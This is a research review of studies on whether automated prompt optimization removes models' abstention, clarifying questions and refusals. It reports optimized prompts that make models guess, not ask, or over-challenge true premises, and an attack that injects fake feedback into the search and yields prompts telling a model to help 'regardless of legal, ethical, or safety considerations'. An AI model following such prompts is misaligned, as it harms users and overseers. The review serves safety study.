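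The second explanation is that the proposer, GPT-5.2, wrote instructions to answer regardless. Most of the failed runs it read for this model were presumably abstentions, since the model abstained on almost every question at the start. A GEPA prompt from the programming tasks shows how a proposer can respond to missing information, as it consists largely of advice on how to guess. It tells the model to infer the likely behavior from the conventions of coding-challenge datasets, accept arguments that the description doesn't mention, and work out unusual constants from expected outputs. It also supplies a formula for one surface-area task and incorrectly states that the formula gives about 78.5 for a radius of 5, when it gives about 157. GPT-4.1-mini never abstained on these tasks anyway, so the prompt didn't suppress any abstentions.

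Models almost never abstained on the medical and programming sets to begin with, so optimization could hardly reduce abstention there. GPT-4.1-mini answered 87.7% of the shortened medical questions correctly, so the remaining text was usually enough to choose the right option, and abstaining would often have been a mistake. On the programming tasks, it got only a third right, so the missing details clearly mattered, yet it never abstained. Richter and colleagues conclude that the models could hardly detect the gaps in either set.

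These results are strong evidence that optimization *can* remove abstention, but weaker evidence about how much it would remove in practice, because a developer's data would rarely consist entirely of incomplete requests. A few could easily get in, for example if a company builds its reference solutions from support cases that staff resolved after phoning the customer. Those solutions would depend on information missing from the customer's first message. We expect a smaller effect when such cases are a small share of the data, but the study has no condition that mixes complete and incomplete requests.

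The comparison also omits the optimized prompts' performance on complete questions, so we can't tell whether they made the model better at ordinary math, or whether they removed some needless abstentions along with the necessary ones. The results table has one figure for each combination, with no spread across repeated searches, so we can't conclude much from small differences between MIPROv2 and GEPA.

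### Searching on answerable questions

Han and Kim asked more broadly whether optimizers damage a prompt's other requirements when the metric scores only one of them. Before the main runs, they preregistered their hypotheses, definitions and statistical tests in their own code repository rather than with an outside registry.

The initial prompt for question answering briefly described the task and stated each requirement in one sentence. The model had to return a single JSON object, keep its answer to 20 words and, on one of the two datasets, cite the passages it relied on. If the passages didn't contain enough information, it had to answer "UNANSWERABLE". The metric checked only whether the answer exactly matched the reference. GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad could rewrite the whole prompt but could not add worked examples.

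Han and Kim used only answerable questions for the search, with 100 for training and 150 for validation from each of two datasets. HotpotQA requires the model to combine facts from several passages, and SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension. Unanswerable questions appeared only in the final test. For HotpotQA, they made 150 unanswerable questions by removing the passages that supported the answer, and mixed these with 300 answerable ones. For SQuAD 2.0, they used 200 of the dataset's own unanswerable questions and 200 answerable ones. The model had to use a fixed word to abstain, so a few lines of code could check whether it had abstained.

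Claude Haiku 4.5 was the task model and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the proposer. Each optimizer ran three times on each dataset. Han and Kim also ran a third task, IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions and does not measure abstention.

In the first results on HotpotQA, abstention appeared to collapse. The model abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions with the initial prompt, but on only 32.7% with GEPA's prompts, 22.2% with MIPROv2's and 58.0% with TextGrad's. Accuracy on the answerable questions more than doubled over the same prompt searches.

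The cause was a limit of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, that Han and Kim had set on every response. The optimized prompts often led the model to write out its reasoning before the JSON object, and many responses reached the limit before the object appeared. Under the preregistered rules, a response with no readable object counted as breaking every content requirement, including the one about abstaining. All 1,629 unreadable responses in the question-answering runs were exactly 200 tokens long.

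To check this, they tested the same HotpotQA prompts again with a cap of 1,024 tokens. Every response now finished.

| HotpotQA, average of three searches | Cap in tokens | Initial prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention on unanswerable questions | 200 | 89.3% | 32.7% | 22.2% | 58.0% |
| Abstention on unanswerable questions | 1,024 | 89.3% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 87.8% |
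| Accuracy on answerable questions | 200 | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 1,024 | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| Responses with no readable answer | 200 | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| Responses with no readable answer | 1,024 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the larger cap, abstention stayed within two points of its starting rate, and accuracy rose further. Han and Kim reached the same conclusion from the original responses by excluding the unreadable ones. Among questions where both the initial and the optimized prompt produced a readable answer, failures to abstain rose by a net of at most one point.

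Anyone who deployed these prompts with a 200-token limit would still have lost the abstentions. The limit also affected unanswerable questions far more than answerable ones. Under GEPA's prompts, 27.5% of all responses hit the limit, but abstention fell by 57 points, which implies that more than half of the responses to unanswerable questions hit it, against roughly 13% of those to answerable ones. Presumably the model needs more words to establish that a fact is missing from several passages than to report one it has found. The search could not detect this problem because its validation questions all had answers. A developer can fix it by raising the limit, whereas a prompt that instructs the model to guess would need rewriting.

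On SQuAD 2.0, every response was readable, and abstention improved under all three optimizers. Han and Kim report that failures fell by a net 2.0 to 5.7 points across the whole test set. Half of that set was unanswerable, so the improvement on the unanswerable questions was about 4 to 11 points. Accuracy also rose, from 35% to between 72% and 78%. Scores on answerable questions can therefore improve without making abstention worse.

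They also looked for each requirement's key phrase in the optimized prompts and found it in 61 of 63 cases, but this search can't detect a new sentence that weakens or contradicts the requirement. A requirement can also stay in the prompt and lose some of its effect, as the format rule did. The rule required the model to return only a JSON object. With the 1,024-token cap, the model wrote reasoning before the object in 2.7% of responses under the initial prompt and in 62.2% under MIPROv2's prompts.

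The study has several weaknesses as a test of whether abstention is safe. It covers one task model, and Han and Kim did the analyses that explain the apparent collapse after seeing the data. Each search could call the task model only 500 times, and scoring one prompt on all 150 validation questions takes 150 calls. The searches explored between one and ten distinct prompts. Han and Kim estimate that the design could miss net changes smaller than about 15 points across a whole test set. On HotpotQA, where a third of the test questions were unanswerable, a 15-point change would correspond to a drop of about 45 points in abstention on those questions. The nine HotpotQA prompts they tested did preserve abstention, but we should be less confident that another nine would.

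### Searches that made models more cautious

If the scoring of the search items is what matters, a metric that rewards caution should produce more cautious prompts. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) provide a good test in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, because they changed the questions in the search but kept the same optimizer and model.

Wang and colleagues studied questions with false premises, such as one asking in which year Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe. The model should correct the premise instead of naming a year. This differs slightly from abstaining for lack of information, but in both cases the model shouldn't give the answer requested. The researchers ran GEPA once with only false-premise questions and once with a mixture of these and normal questions. A judge graded each response from 0 to 5. The top grade required a clear correction for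 a false-premise question and a direct answer without needless doubts for a normal one.

The table shows how often Gemini 3 Flash received the top grade on Cancer-Myth, a set of questions about cancer, when it had no retrieved documents.

| Prompt | False-premise questions | Normal questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimized | 29% | 100% |
| GEPA, false-premise questions only | 97% | 21% |
| GEPA, both kinds of question | 50% | 96% |

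The prompt found by searching on false-premise questions alone made the model challenge almost everything. The judge found that the model rejected a true premise outright, or refused to answer because of it, on 15% of the normal questions, and that the model's doubts dominated the response on another 60%. The much smaller Gemma 4 E4B changed in the same direction. The share of its responses that received the top grade rose from 3% to 62% on false-premise questions and fell from 100% to 64% on normal ones.

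How bad this is depends on how common false premises are. Wang and colleagues labeled 100 questions that real users had asked chatbots and found false premises in about 13%. At that rate, Gemini 3 Flash would earn the top grade on about 91% of questions with the unoptimized prompt, 90% with the prompt from the mixed search, and 31% with the prompt from the false-premise search.

The effect also seems to occur only when the model has room to improve. On a set of search-engine questions where Gemini 3 Flash already corrected most false premises, the same kind of one-sided search changed little, and 98% of normal questions still got the top grade. A limitation of all these results is that Gemini 3 Flash also acted as the proposer and the judge.

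A proposer can also write a cautious rule when nobody set out to reward caution. In *Beyond the Answer*, Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) used a simplified version of GEPA to improve prompts for writing proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The starting prompt contained nothing about false statements. The final one included an instruction to test small values before attempting a proof. If the statement turned out to be false, the model was supposed to prove that a counterexample exists and leave the original theorem marked as unproved, without changing it into something it could prove.

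The rule's example is an inequality that is supposed to hold for every natural number *n*. When *n* is 1, it reduces to 1 < 1, so the statement really is false. The proposer probably read a failed attempt at this theorem and worked out why it had failed.

Such a rule loses few points in Lean. A model can guess a multiple-choice answer, but the proof checker rejects any attempt to prove a false theorem, so attempting one earns nothing. The rule may even have raised scores, because Lean accepts a file with an unproved theorem and only issues a warning, so a lenient scorer could have counted the response as a success. Pandey and colleagues didn't test the rule separately. DeepSeek-V3.2, the model they used for the search, went from 92% to 100% on the algebra problems, but by then the prompt had also gained a lot of other advice about Lean. A prompt they wrote by hand, with a shorter version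 of the rule, reached 97%.

### Why the two main studies differ

| | Richter and colleagues | Han and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable items in the search | All items, with abstention scored as a failure | None |
| Instruction to abstain | None in the initial prompt | Explicit, with a fixed word to use |
| Search budget | GEPA: 10 epochs with a population of 8 prompts. MIPROv2: 18 instructions and 18 sets of demonstrations | At most 500 calls to the task model, and 1 to 10 distinct prompts |
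| Task models | GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 32B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Proposer | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |

The first row is the best candidate, because only the first study's metric strongly rewarded removing abstention. Wang and colleagues' results add some support, since changing only the questions used in the search turned a model from too trusting to far too suspicious. But they never scored a correct challenge as a failure, so applying their result here is an inference.

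MIPROv2's demonstrations may also have led to the same outcome. In Richter and colleagues' study, only runs that scored as correct could become demonstrations, and in all of those runs the model had answered an incomplete question and happened to be right. Such demonstrations would show the model that it should answer incomplete questions. Han and Kim didn't allow demonstrations, so their version of MIPROv2 could not have had this effect.

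The instruction to abstain could also explain a good part of the difference. GPT-4.1-mini had no such instruction on the math questions, so its tendency to abstain came from its training, and a new sentence about always giving a final answer might override it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a clear rule for abstaining and an approved way to follow it. The proposers never saw a run in which following that rule was correct but still lost a point, so they had little reason to remove it. These runs therefore don't show whether the rule would survive if following it regularly lost points. In the invented shop example, the rule "If a request is unclear, ask" was gone after one round.

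Search budget looks less important. Ten epochs of GEPA on 150 training questions, in batches of three, would be about 500 rounds if an epoch means one pass through the data, which is much more searching than 500 calls allow. But Wang and colleagues also limited GEPA to 500 calls, and their prompts changed the model's behavior drastically. A small budget is evidently enough when the score strongly favors one kind of behavior. A larger budget might still produce side effects that Han and Kim's searches were too short to find.

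The effect isn't limited to one model. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 32B come from different developers, and before optimization they abstained on 94.6% and 62.3% of GSM8K-Abstain questions, respectively. Both rates fell a long way after optimization. Optimized prompts might reduce abstention less in Claude Haiku 4.5, or Claude Sonnet 5.5 might be less likely than GPT-5.2 to write instructions to guess, but neither study can show this because they have no model in common.

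### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to cross the main differences in a single study. GSM8K-Abstain and MMLU-Math-Abstain suit this well, because each shortened question has a complete original. The search data could take three forms:

- complete questions only
- complete questions with some shortened ones, scored against the original answers
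- the same mixture, but with abstention as the correct response to the shortened questions

Each of these would run with and without an instruction to abstain in the initial prompt, giving six conditions. The optimizer, budget and proposer would stay fixed. The experimenters would repeat all six conditions with GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 as task models. They would run several searches in each condition because the result of a single search depends partly on chance.

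If the scoring is responsible, abstention should fall when shortened questions count as failures and stay steady in the other two forms, with or without the instruction. If the instruction protected abstention in Han and Kim's study, prompts that start with it should keep the model abstaining even when abstaining loses points. If the model matters most, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 should behave differently under identical conditions. The causes could also combine. The instruction might preserve abstention when a few questions are mislabeled but not when many are, which could be tested by varying the share of shortened questions, perhaps from 5% to the 100% that Richter and colleagues used.

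Running both math sets would also help to show whether the score or the proposer causes abstention to fall. Suppose a fifth of the questions are shortened and the model initially abstains on all of those. If guesses succeed 31% of the time, as they did for GPT-4.1-mini on the multiple-choice set, guessing adds about six points to the score. On GSM8K-Abstain, where that model gained about one right answer from 720 extra attempts, guessing adds almost nothing. A revised prompt could still enter GEPA's pool without a lucky guess by doing better on the complete questions. If abstention fell as far on GSM8K-Abstain as on the multiple-choice set, the likely cause would be what the proposer writes.

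The test should include both versions of every question and record how the answer to each one changes, because totals can hide many of these changes. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) compared individual answers before and after optimization. On a set of 49 legal questions, one optimized prompt fixed 8 answers and broke 9, a net change of only one. However, the paper's method sorts answers only into correct and incorrect. Abstentions on these terms count as incorrect, so the method registers no change when a model stops abstaining and gives a wrong answer. For GPT-4.1-mini on GSM8K-Abstain, it would miss nearly all of the roughly 720 questions on which the model stopped abstaining. The crossed experiment would need to count right, wrong and abstained answers separately for complete and shortened questions, so that the loss of a needless abstention isn't mistaken for the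 loss of a necessary one.

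## Do optimized prompts make agents ask fewer questions?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would use GEPA or MIPROv2 to optimize an agent's prompt for task completion alone and count its clarifying questions, or its handovers to a person, before and after. The abstention rates that Richter and colleagues measured include some requests for clarification, so part of the drop they found was probably a drop in questions. That finding may not apply to agents in use, because nobody answered the questions during the search and an agent in use normally has a user who can reply.

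The remaining evidence is indirect. It covers optimizers applied to agents that can ask questions or hand over the task, prompts that change how often an agent asks, and the scores agents get when they ask.

### Optimizers for agents that can ask or hand over

Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents*, came closest to running the missing experiment. They gave agents vague versions of tasks from four environments, including τ²-bench and the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench. A simulated user had the full version of each task, and the agent could ask the user questions in plain text or through a form. The optimizer worked much like GEPA.

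Ma and colleagues optimized prompts only for task success, and the optimized prompts achieved the highest task success. They also scored how well the agent recovered missing information. They noted that optimization could raise this score by improving the agent's questions, or lower it by making the agent ask fewer questions to finish faster. The score can't replace a count of questions, because better questions can raise it even when the agent asks fewer of them.

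The proposer also saw the full task specifications, including the details the agent had to ask for. If most users in the training tasks wanted the same thing, the proposer could write that into the prompt as a default. The agent would then stop asking and still score well, except when a user wanted something else.

The closest work on handovers is *CAPO* (Dong, Pryzant and colleagues, 2026), which optimized agents' prompts on τ²-bench under several limits at once, including one on transfers to a person. Each limit has a weight that rises while the best prompts exceed the limit and falls when they are below it. One version of this method met every limit in all six combinations of three service domains and two task models. No optimizer with fixed weights or Pareto selection met every limit in more than one combination.

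Limiting how often agents transfer cases to a person makes sense if they hand over cases they could resolve themselves. But an agent that never transfers anything also meets the limit, so only the task score can penalize it for failing to transfer customers who need a person. A developer could also limit these missed transfers, but someone would first have to label the cases that should be transferred.

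### A coding prompt that fills gaps by guessing

The GEPA prompt for Richter and colleagues' incomplete programming tasks is largely advice on how to guess. It includes a note that a description may be ambiguous, but never mentions asking as an option. It also requires the whole answer to be a runnable script inside one code block, which leaves no place for a question.

One line forbids "interactive input prompts," which means that the finished program shouldn't wait for someone to type something, because the automatic tests would hang. The line isn't about the agent asking the user questions.

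Two of the prompt's rules have the model guess instead of asking. In one task, the model has to check whether certain bits of a number are set, but the description doesn't make clear whether to count positions from zero or from one. The prompt tells the model to try both and return "true" if either fits. In another, a function called `degree_radian` should return about 6,875 for an input of 120. The prompt says this may involve a nonstandard constant and tells the model to work backward from the example. But 120 radians is about 6,875 degrees, so the function converts in the opposite direction from what its name suggests, which the model could have learned by asking the user one question.

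The advice barely helped GPT-4.1-mini, which still solved only about 34% of the tasks. It solved 87.6% when another model, which could see the reference solution and followed an optimized guideline, added the missing details to the request.

The prompt did not make the model ask fewer questions, because the model never abstained on these tasks to begin with. The same rules would probably discourage an agent from using a tool for asking questions if it had one, but Richter and colleagues did not test this.

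### How much a short instruction can change

The wording of a prompt affects how often an agent asks questions, just as it affects how often it abstains. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted important details from complete agent tasks and gave the agent a tool for questioning a simulated user. They then added different notes about the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's system prompt on tasks from MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark.

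The agent asked 266 questions in 300 runs when a note said that the user was sitting in the session and that the agent should not guess. It asked 124 when the note said that the user was very busy and that the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, and 186 with neither note. The agent reached 64.9% of the tasks' checkpoints with the first note, 56.0% with the second, and 39.3% when it had no way to ask.

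The note that discouraged questions lowered the score because the simulated user gave useful answers. An optimizer choosing between these prompts would keep the one that led to more questions, but it would have no such reason to prefer that prompt in a test where nobody replies.

Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, found a similar effect with 211 deliberately ambiguous web-search problems, mostly in Chinese. Reminding ten models to look out for ambiguity and ask when necessary raised their average number of questions per problem from 0.55 to 1.05. Their mean accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.7%.

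The gain varied by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 12 points, while Claude Opus 4.7 and MiniMax M2.7 each lost about one point despite asking questions almost twice as often. An optimizer tuning either of those models for accuracy would probably drop the reminder, even though the user does answer them.

Developers also write prompts by hand that discourage questions. OpenAI's 2025 prompting guide for GPT-4.1 recommends telling an agent to keep going, without handing control back to the user, until it has fully resolved the request. OpenAI reported that this reminder, together with one about using tools and one about planning, raised its internal score on SWE-bench Verified by close to 20%. The figure covers all three reminders, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the first. The benchmark has no user to answer questions, so stopping to ask could lower the score but not raise it.

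OpenAI's guide for GPT-5, from later in 2025, includes a stronger sample instruction, which tells the agent not to ask the person to clarify or confirm assumptions, but to choose the most reasonable one, continue and report it afterward. The guide also advises developers to make agents quicker to ask before a risky action, such as a payment, than before a search. Optimizing a prompt only for a completion score provides no incentive to add this second piece of advice, because the score doesn't distinguish a wrong payment from a wrong search.

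### How often agents ask now

Current agents rarely ask questions, even when a request leaves out something important. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio. Each task has one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, context or constraints are ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses, three times per version, for 20,160 runs in total.

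On the incomplete versions, agents in a harness called NullClaw asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs, compared with averages of 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three harnesses. Asking rates varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models, mostly because of NullClaw. This fits the evidence that wording matters, since a harness assembles the context a model receives, but harnesses also differ in their code.

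*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a web browser. A language model played 44 users, such as a retired person or a busy manager, and rephrased 74 tasks in their words. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, attempted each task five times, once in the original wording and once in the wording of each of four users. The agents could ask up to five questions per run. They asked 609 in 3,330 runs, or about 18 per 100.

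Only 24% of those questions concerned a requirement that the user had left out. Some of the others may still have been worthwhile, such as requests for confirmation before sending a message. An optimized prompt could remove most of an agent's questions without losing any that would have recovered a missing requirement. It could also remove only the questions about missing requirements, and the total would fall modestly. An experiment would have to record what each question was about to distinguish these cases.

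Agents can ask questions much more often when they have a dedicated tool for asking and the missing details are essential. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 used the tool in 97% of runs on the MCP-Atlas tasks and 81% of runs on software repair, while Gemini 3 Flash used it in 50% and 0%, respectively. These models are no longer current, but because rates can vary this much, any future experiment should start with an agent that does ask.

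### How a metric can credit a question

To credit a question, a metric needs some way to estimate what would have happened after a reply.

AM-Bench does this without simulating a user. Its agents receive no reply, but the benchmark also contains runs in which the same model and harness had the complete task. If an agent asks a question, AM-Bench replaces the result of that run with the average result of the complete version:

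$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1-C)\,J + C\,F$$

Here *J* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if not, *C* is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if not, and *F* is the success rate of the matching complete runs. An agent that asks and then stops would normally score 0, but if it succeeds on the complete task in two runs out of three, it gets 0.67 for asking.

The table shows the results for all models and harnesses together. "Completion" means the agent did the work, while "success" also requires it to respect the task's constraints, such as not opening protected files.

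| Version of the task | Completion | Success | Success with questions credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

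The last row is the most worrying for prompt optimization. When the request omitted a constraint, agents completed slightly more tasks than with the full request, but every completed run broke the constraint. Giving credit for questions added only 3.2 points, which implies that agents asked in roughly 4% of these runs. A developer who optimizes for completion would see no problem here, and an instruction never to stop for permission would not lower the completion score.

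Huang, Li and colleagues use this substitution to estimate how much questions could help, not to train or select anything. If it were used as an optimizer's objective, it could be exploited, because every run that requests task-relevant information gets the full value of *F*, even if the request doesn't concern what is missing. A prompt that makes the agent request any task-relevant information on every incomplete task would score about 76.5%, far above any figure in the last column. Results on PersonaCUABench suggest that this would be a serious overestimate, since most questions there did not ask about the omitted requirements.

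A simulated user who replies closes part of this loophole, because an irrelevant question then brings no useful information. Asking one still never lowers the agent's score, so the developer also needs to penalize each question. Pu and colleagues measured the gain per question but didn't apply a penalty. The table below applies different penalties to their results for the notes about the user, subtracting percentage points from the checkpoint score for each question asked per run.

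| Note about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Score, questions free | Score, 20 points per question | Score, 40 points per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User is present, do not guess | 266 | 64.9 | 47.2 | 29.4 |
| User is available | 241 | 63.1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| No note | 186 | 62.6 | 50.2 | 37.8 |
| User is very busy | 124 | 56.0 | 47.7 | 39.5 |

The prompt that encourages questions scores best if the penalty for a question is less than about 9 points. From there up to about 32 points, leaving out the note is best, and above that the "very busy" note is best. The differences between neighboring prompts are small and come from one model, so the exact thresholds mean little. But the calculation shows that a developer who doesn't choose a penalty is still using one implicitly, which is zero if asking the user doesn't lower the score.

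Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) rewarded questions for being relevant to the task and answerable by the user, rather than penalizing every question equally. They rewrote software bug reports to leave out details, which cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Leaving out error messages seemed to lower it most. They then used reinforcement learning to train CLARITI, a small model that writes questions before a separate coding agent starts work. The agent solved 36.8% of the incomplete reports with either CLARITI's or GPT-5's questions, but CLARITI asked 3.0 questions per report and GPT-5 asked 5.1.

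A question counted as answerable if its answer appeared in the original bug report. A program can check this without a person, but a real user might know more or less than they wrote down. The result still shows that asking fewer questions can be an improvement. If GEPA had reduced the number from 5.1 to 3.0 with no loss of success, it would be wrong to call that suppressed clarification.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, measured the value of a question most directly. Their method stops a conversation at a given point and continues it in two ways, several times each. In one version the agent first asks about a chosen detail, and in the other it carries on as it normally would. The value of the question is the difference between the two average results:

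$$\hat g = \bar U_{\text{ask}} - \bar U_{\text{proceed}}$$

The method compares the results of asking now with those of continuing without asking, including any interaction costs the benchmark sets. In the second case the agent can still ask later, so the method gives no credit for a question it would soon have asked anyway. A small controller learns to predict the difference in results and asks only if the prediction is above zero. With the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, the full method had the highest average score in all ten settings tested. On a test of whether the agent asks when an instruction is incomplete and proceeds when it is complete, it scored 84.0%, against 77.5% for the best alternative.

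A question can be informative without helping the agent complete the task. If two flights are on the same airline but arrive at different times, asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about the user but doesn't help to choose a flight. Asking about an arrival deadline would help. When the researchers used information gained instead of task value to decide which questions to try in training, scores were 3.3 points lower on τ²-bench's airline tasks and 2.0 points lower on its telecom tasks than with no guidance.

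CLARITI and CLEAT change model weights, so neither shows that a prompt optimizer would keep good questions. GEPA could use the same scores, though. After a run in which the agent asks a question, the developer's metric could repeat the task without the question and return the difference in score, along with a sentence such as "Asking which order the customer meant raised success from 60% to 95%." This would at least double the runs for those items, and it requires an environment that can return to the same point in a conversation.

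### How simulated users distort the score

All of these methods except AM-Bench's use a language model to play the user, and an optimizer will adapt the prompt to that model's habits. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which 451 people replaced the simulated customers of τ-bench. The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the people, and gave more complete information at the start.

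Simulated users can make clarifying questions look either less or more useful than they are with real customers. If simulated users say everything in their first message, an agent rarely needs to ask, and an optimizer may discard an instruction to ask questions that would have helped real customers. If they give patient, complete answers, each question looks more valuable than it would with someone who replies "not sure" or leaves.

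The rules for the simulated user matter too. In LHAW, it answers only questions about the deleted details and tells the agent to use its judgment on everything else. Richter and colleagues gave their simulated user the reference answer. If a missing detail wasn't clear from that answer, the simulated user had to infer one that made the problem solvable, something real users can't do.

*GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes changes to τ²-bench's simulated customers because they ended some conversations too early and caused failures. In telecom tasks, the customer is now instructed not to signal a transfer until the agent has clearly said that it is transferring them. Without this rule, an agent that only offers a transfer can fail the task, and an optimizer could learn to write prompts that stop the agent from offering one.

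In retail tasks, the revised customer restates its original requirement when the agent offers options, instead of picking one. If the agent asks "The older pair or the newer pair?", the customer may repeat its original request. This rule keeps the customer faithful to the script, but it makes multiple-choice questions less useful than they would be with a real person.

A realistic reply can even lower the score. Li and colleagues reran GPT-6 Astra and required it to ask at least one question before acting. On action tasks with the original wording, completion fell from 0.583 to 0.472. The simulated user had added constraints that weren't in the original instruction, while the automatic checker still expected the original outcome. The forced question didn't help with the rephrased requests either, where completion went from 0.434 to 0.421.

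The same checker penalized agents for following instructions. In 138 cases, or 11.2% of those where a rephrased request scored lower than the original, the user had asked to see a draft or take the last step personally. The agent correctly stopped, and the checker recorded a failure. An optimizer using this checker could be rewarded for adding "complete the final step without waiting" to the prompt, even though those users wanted the agent to wait. To remove that incentive, the developer has to update the expected outcome when the user adds a condition, as well as simulate the reply.

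### Optimized guidelines that made models ask more

Richter and colleagues also used GEPA to optimize a guideline, rather than the task model's prompt, and this led to more questions. The guideline lists the details a user should include in a request. The score was still task accuracy, and the requests were still incomplete.

During the search, a second model played a well-informed user. It received the incomplete request, the reference answer and the current guideline, and wrote a fuller request. The task model saw only this new request. GEPA kept guidelines that led to more correct answers, which favored guidelines that covered the details that mattered. Under the resulting guideline for programming tasks, users should give exact function names, the order of the inputs, and what should happen in unusual cases.

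A guideline could score well by having the second model copy the answer into the request. To prevent this, the researchers measured how much of the answer's text appeared in each new request and rejected requests above a limit. They also rejected phrases such as "the final answer is." These checks catch copied text but can miss a paraphrase. If all eight attempts failed, the task model received the original incomplete request.

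The researchers then placed the guideline in GPT-4.1-mini's system prompt, with handwritten instructions to use it as a checklist. The model was supposed to ask the user if the request didn't explicitly state an item or left several plausible values for it, and to answer otherwise. It abstained much more often than with no system prompt or a generic one, where abstaining again includes asking for information.

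The largest increases came on the medical and programming tasks, where the model had almost never abstained before. The model could find missing information when it had a checklist of what to look for. It also abstained less often on complete requests than on incomplete ones, so the checklist didn't just make it ask every time. The model also solved more of the programming and math tasks when a simulated user answered its questions.

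The handwritten instructions to ask questions explain part of the result, because GEPA never optimized the checklist in conversations where the task model itself asked questions. Further optimization of the whole system prompt could remove those instructions if it were scored on incomplete tasks with no one to reply. A developer who wants to keep them could leave them outside the checklist and let GEPA edit only the checklist.

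## Do optimized prompts weaken refusals of harmful requests?

Optimized prompts can badly weaken refusals, but the clear cases so far involve a score that rewards harmful answers, feedback that an attacker has corrupted, or a search run entirely on harmful requests. Most developers optimize for success on ordinary tasks, such as math problems or parcel returns. These tasks rarely include anything to refuse, so the score rarely penalizes refusals, and any loss of them would be unintended.

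No study appears to have directly tested whether prompt optimization accidentally weakens refusals, by optimizing a prompt on harmless tasks and counting refusals on a standard safety set before and after. Some studies of objectives that account for refusals report safety scores for accuracy-only searches, but only as a baseline. The other evidence comes from agents that reuse advice from earlier tasks, automated searches over workflows, and agents that developers built by hand. Refusals fell sharply in some of these systems and not at all in others.

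### When the score or the feedback favors harmful answers

*When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026) found that optimizers aimed at harmful output made every model in its tests less safe.

In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which a developer wants a helpful assistant but someone else tampers with the prompt search. They used TextGrad, with GPT-4.1 as both task model and proposer, and started from the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." They took 100 requests for the search and 300 for the test from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Each search ran for 50 steps, with 10 requests per step.

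They measured the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which the model produces the harmful content. They compared the initial prompt with the worst prompt from any step.

| Score and feedback | Harmful share of search requests | Initial prompt | Worst prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 100% | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Correctness | 100% | 0.08 | 0.27 | +0.18 |
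| Helpfulness, with fake feedback | 100% | 0.07 | 0.30 | +0.23 |
| Helpfulness, with fake feedback and the defense | 100% | 0.07 | 0.15 | +0.07 |
| Helpfulness, with fake feedback | 10% | 0.08 | 0.18 | +0.10 |
| Correctness, with fake feedback | 100% | 0.08 | 0.56 | +0.48 |
| Harmfulness, labeled as helpfulness | 100% | 0.07 | 0.54 | +0.48 |

(Some changes differ by 0.01 from the columns beside them because of rounding.)

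In the last row, the researchers told the proposer to make the assistant more helpful but gave it a harmfulness score. The proposer saw this score only as a number, yet it worked out how to raise it. One of its prompts told the model to be helpful "regardless of legal, ethical, or safety considerations." A different optimizer, Trace, produced a similar rise of 0.45.

In the fake-feedback runs, the attacker can't change the score and can only submit requests containing text that imitates feedback. One resulting prompt had a section headed "Minimizing Refusals." The defense marks where each user's request begins and ends, so the proposer can tell it from real feedback. This cut the rise in attack success rate from 0.23 to 0.07, and the average helpfulness score was as high as in a search without tampering. However, the worst prompt still doubled the attack success rate.

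A developer wouldn't necessarily deploy the worst of the 50 prompts. In the run that rewarded harmfulness, the average score over the search was 0.18. With Trace it was 0.08, the same as at the start, even though one prompt reached 0.53. Stopping at a random step would probably give a much safer prompt than the worst one, but most optimizers keep the highest-scoring prompt, which would be among the most harmful here.

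### Honest scores on harmful requests

The first two rows of the table involve no tampering, so they are the closest to a test of whether optimization weakens refusals by accident. When the score was helpfulness, the proposer rewrote the prompt to prioritize safety as soon as it had read the first batch of harmful requests. No later prompt was less safe than the initial one. The proposer's training presumably contributed to this, as it presumably did to the rule about illegal activities in the DSPy log.

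When prompts were optimized for correctness, attack success rose by 0.18. It rose by 0.16 when they were scored by a second reward model, trained on a different set of human preferences. Refusals held up only under the helpfulness score. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues suggest that this score also partly rewarded harmlessness, while the other two measured usefulness more narrowly. This fits Richter and colleagues' results, where abstention collapsed under a score that gave it no credit.

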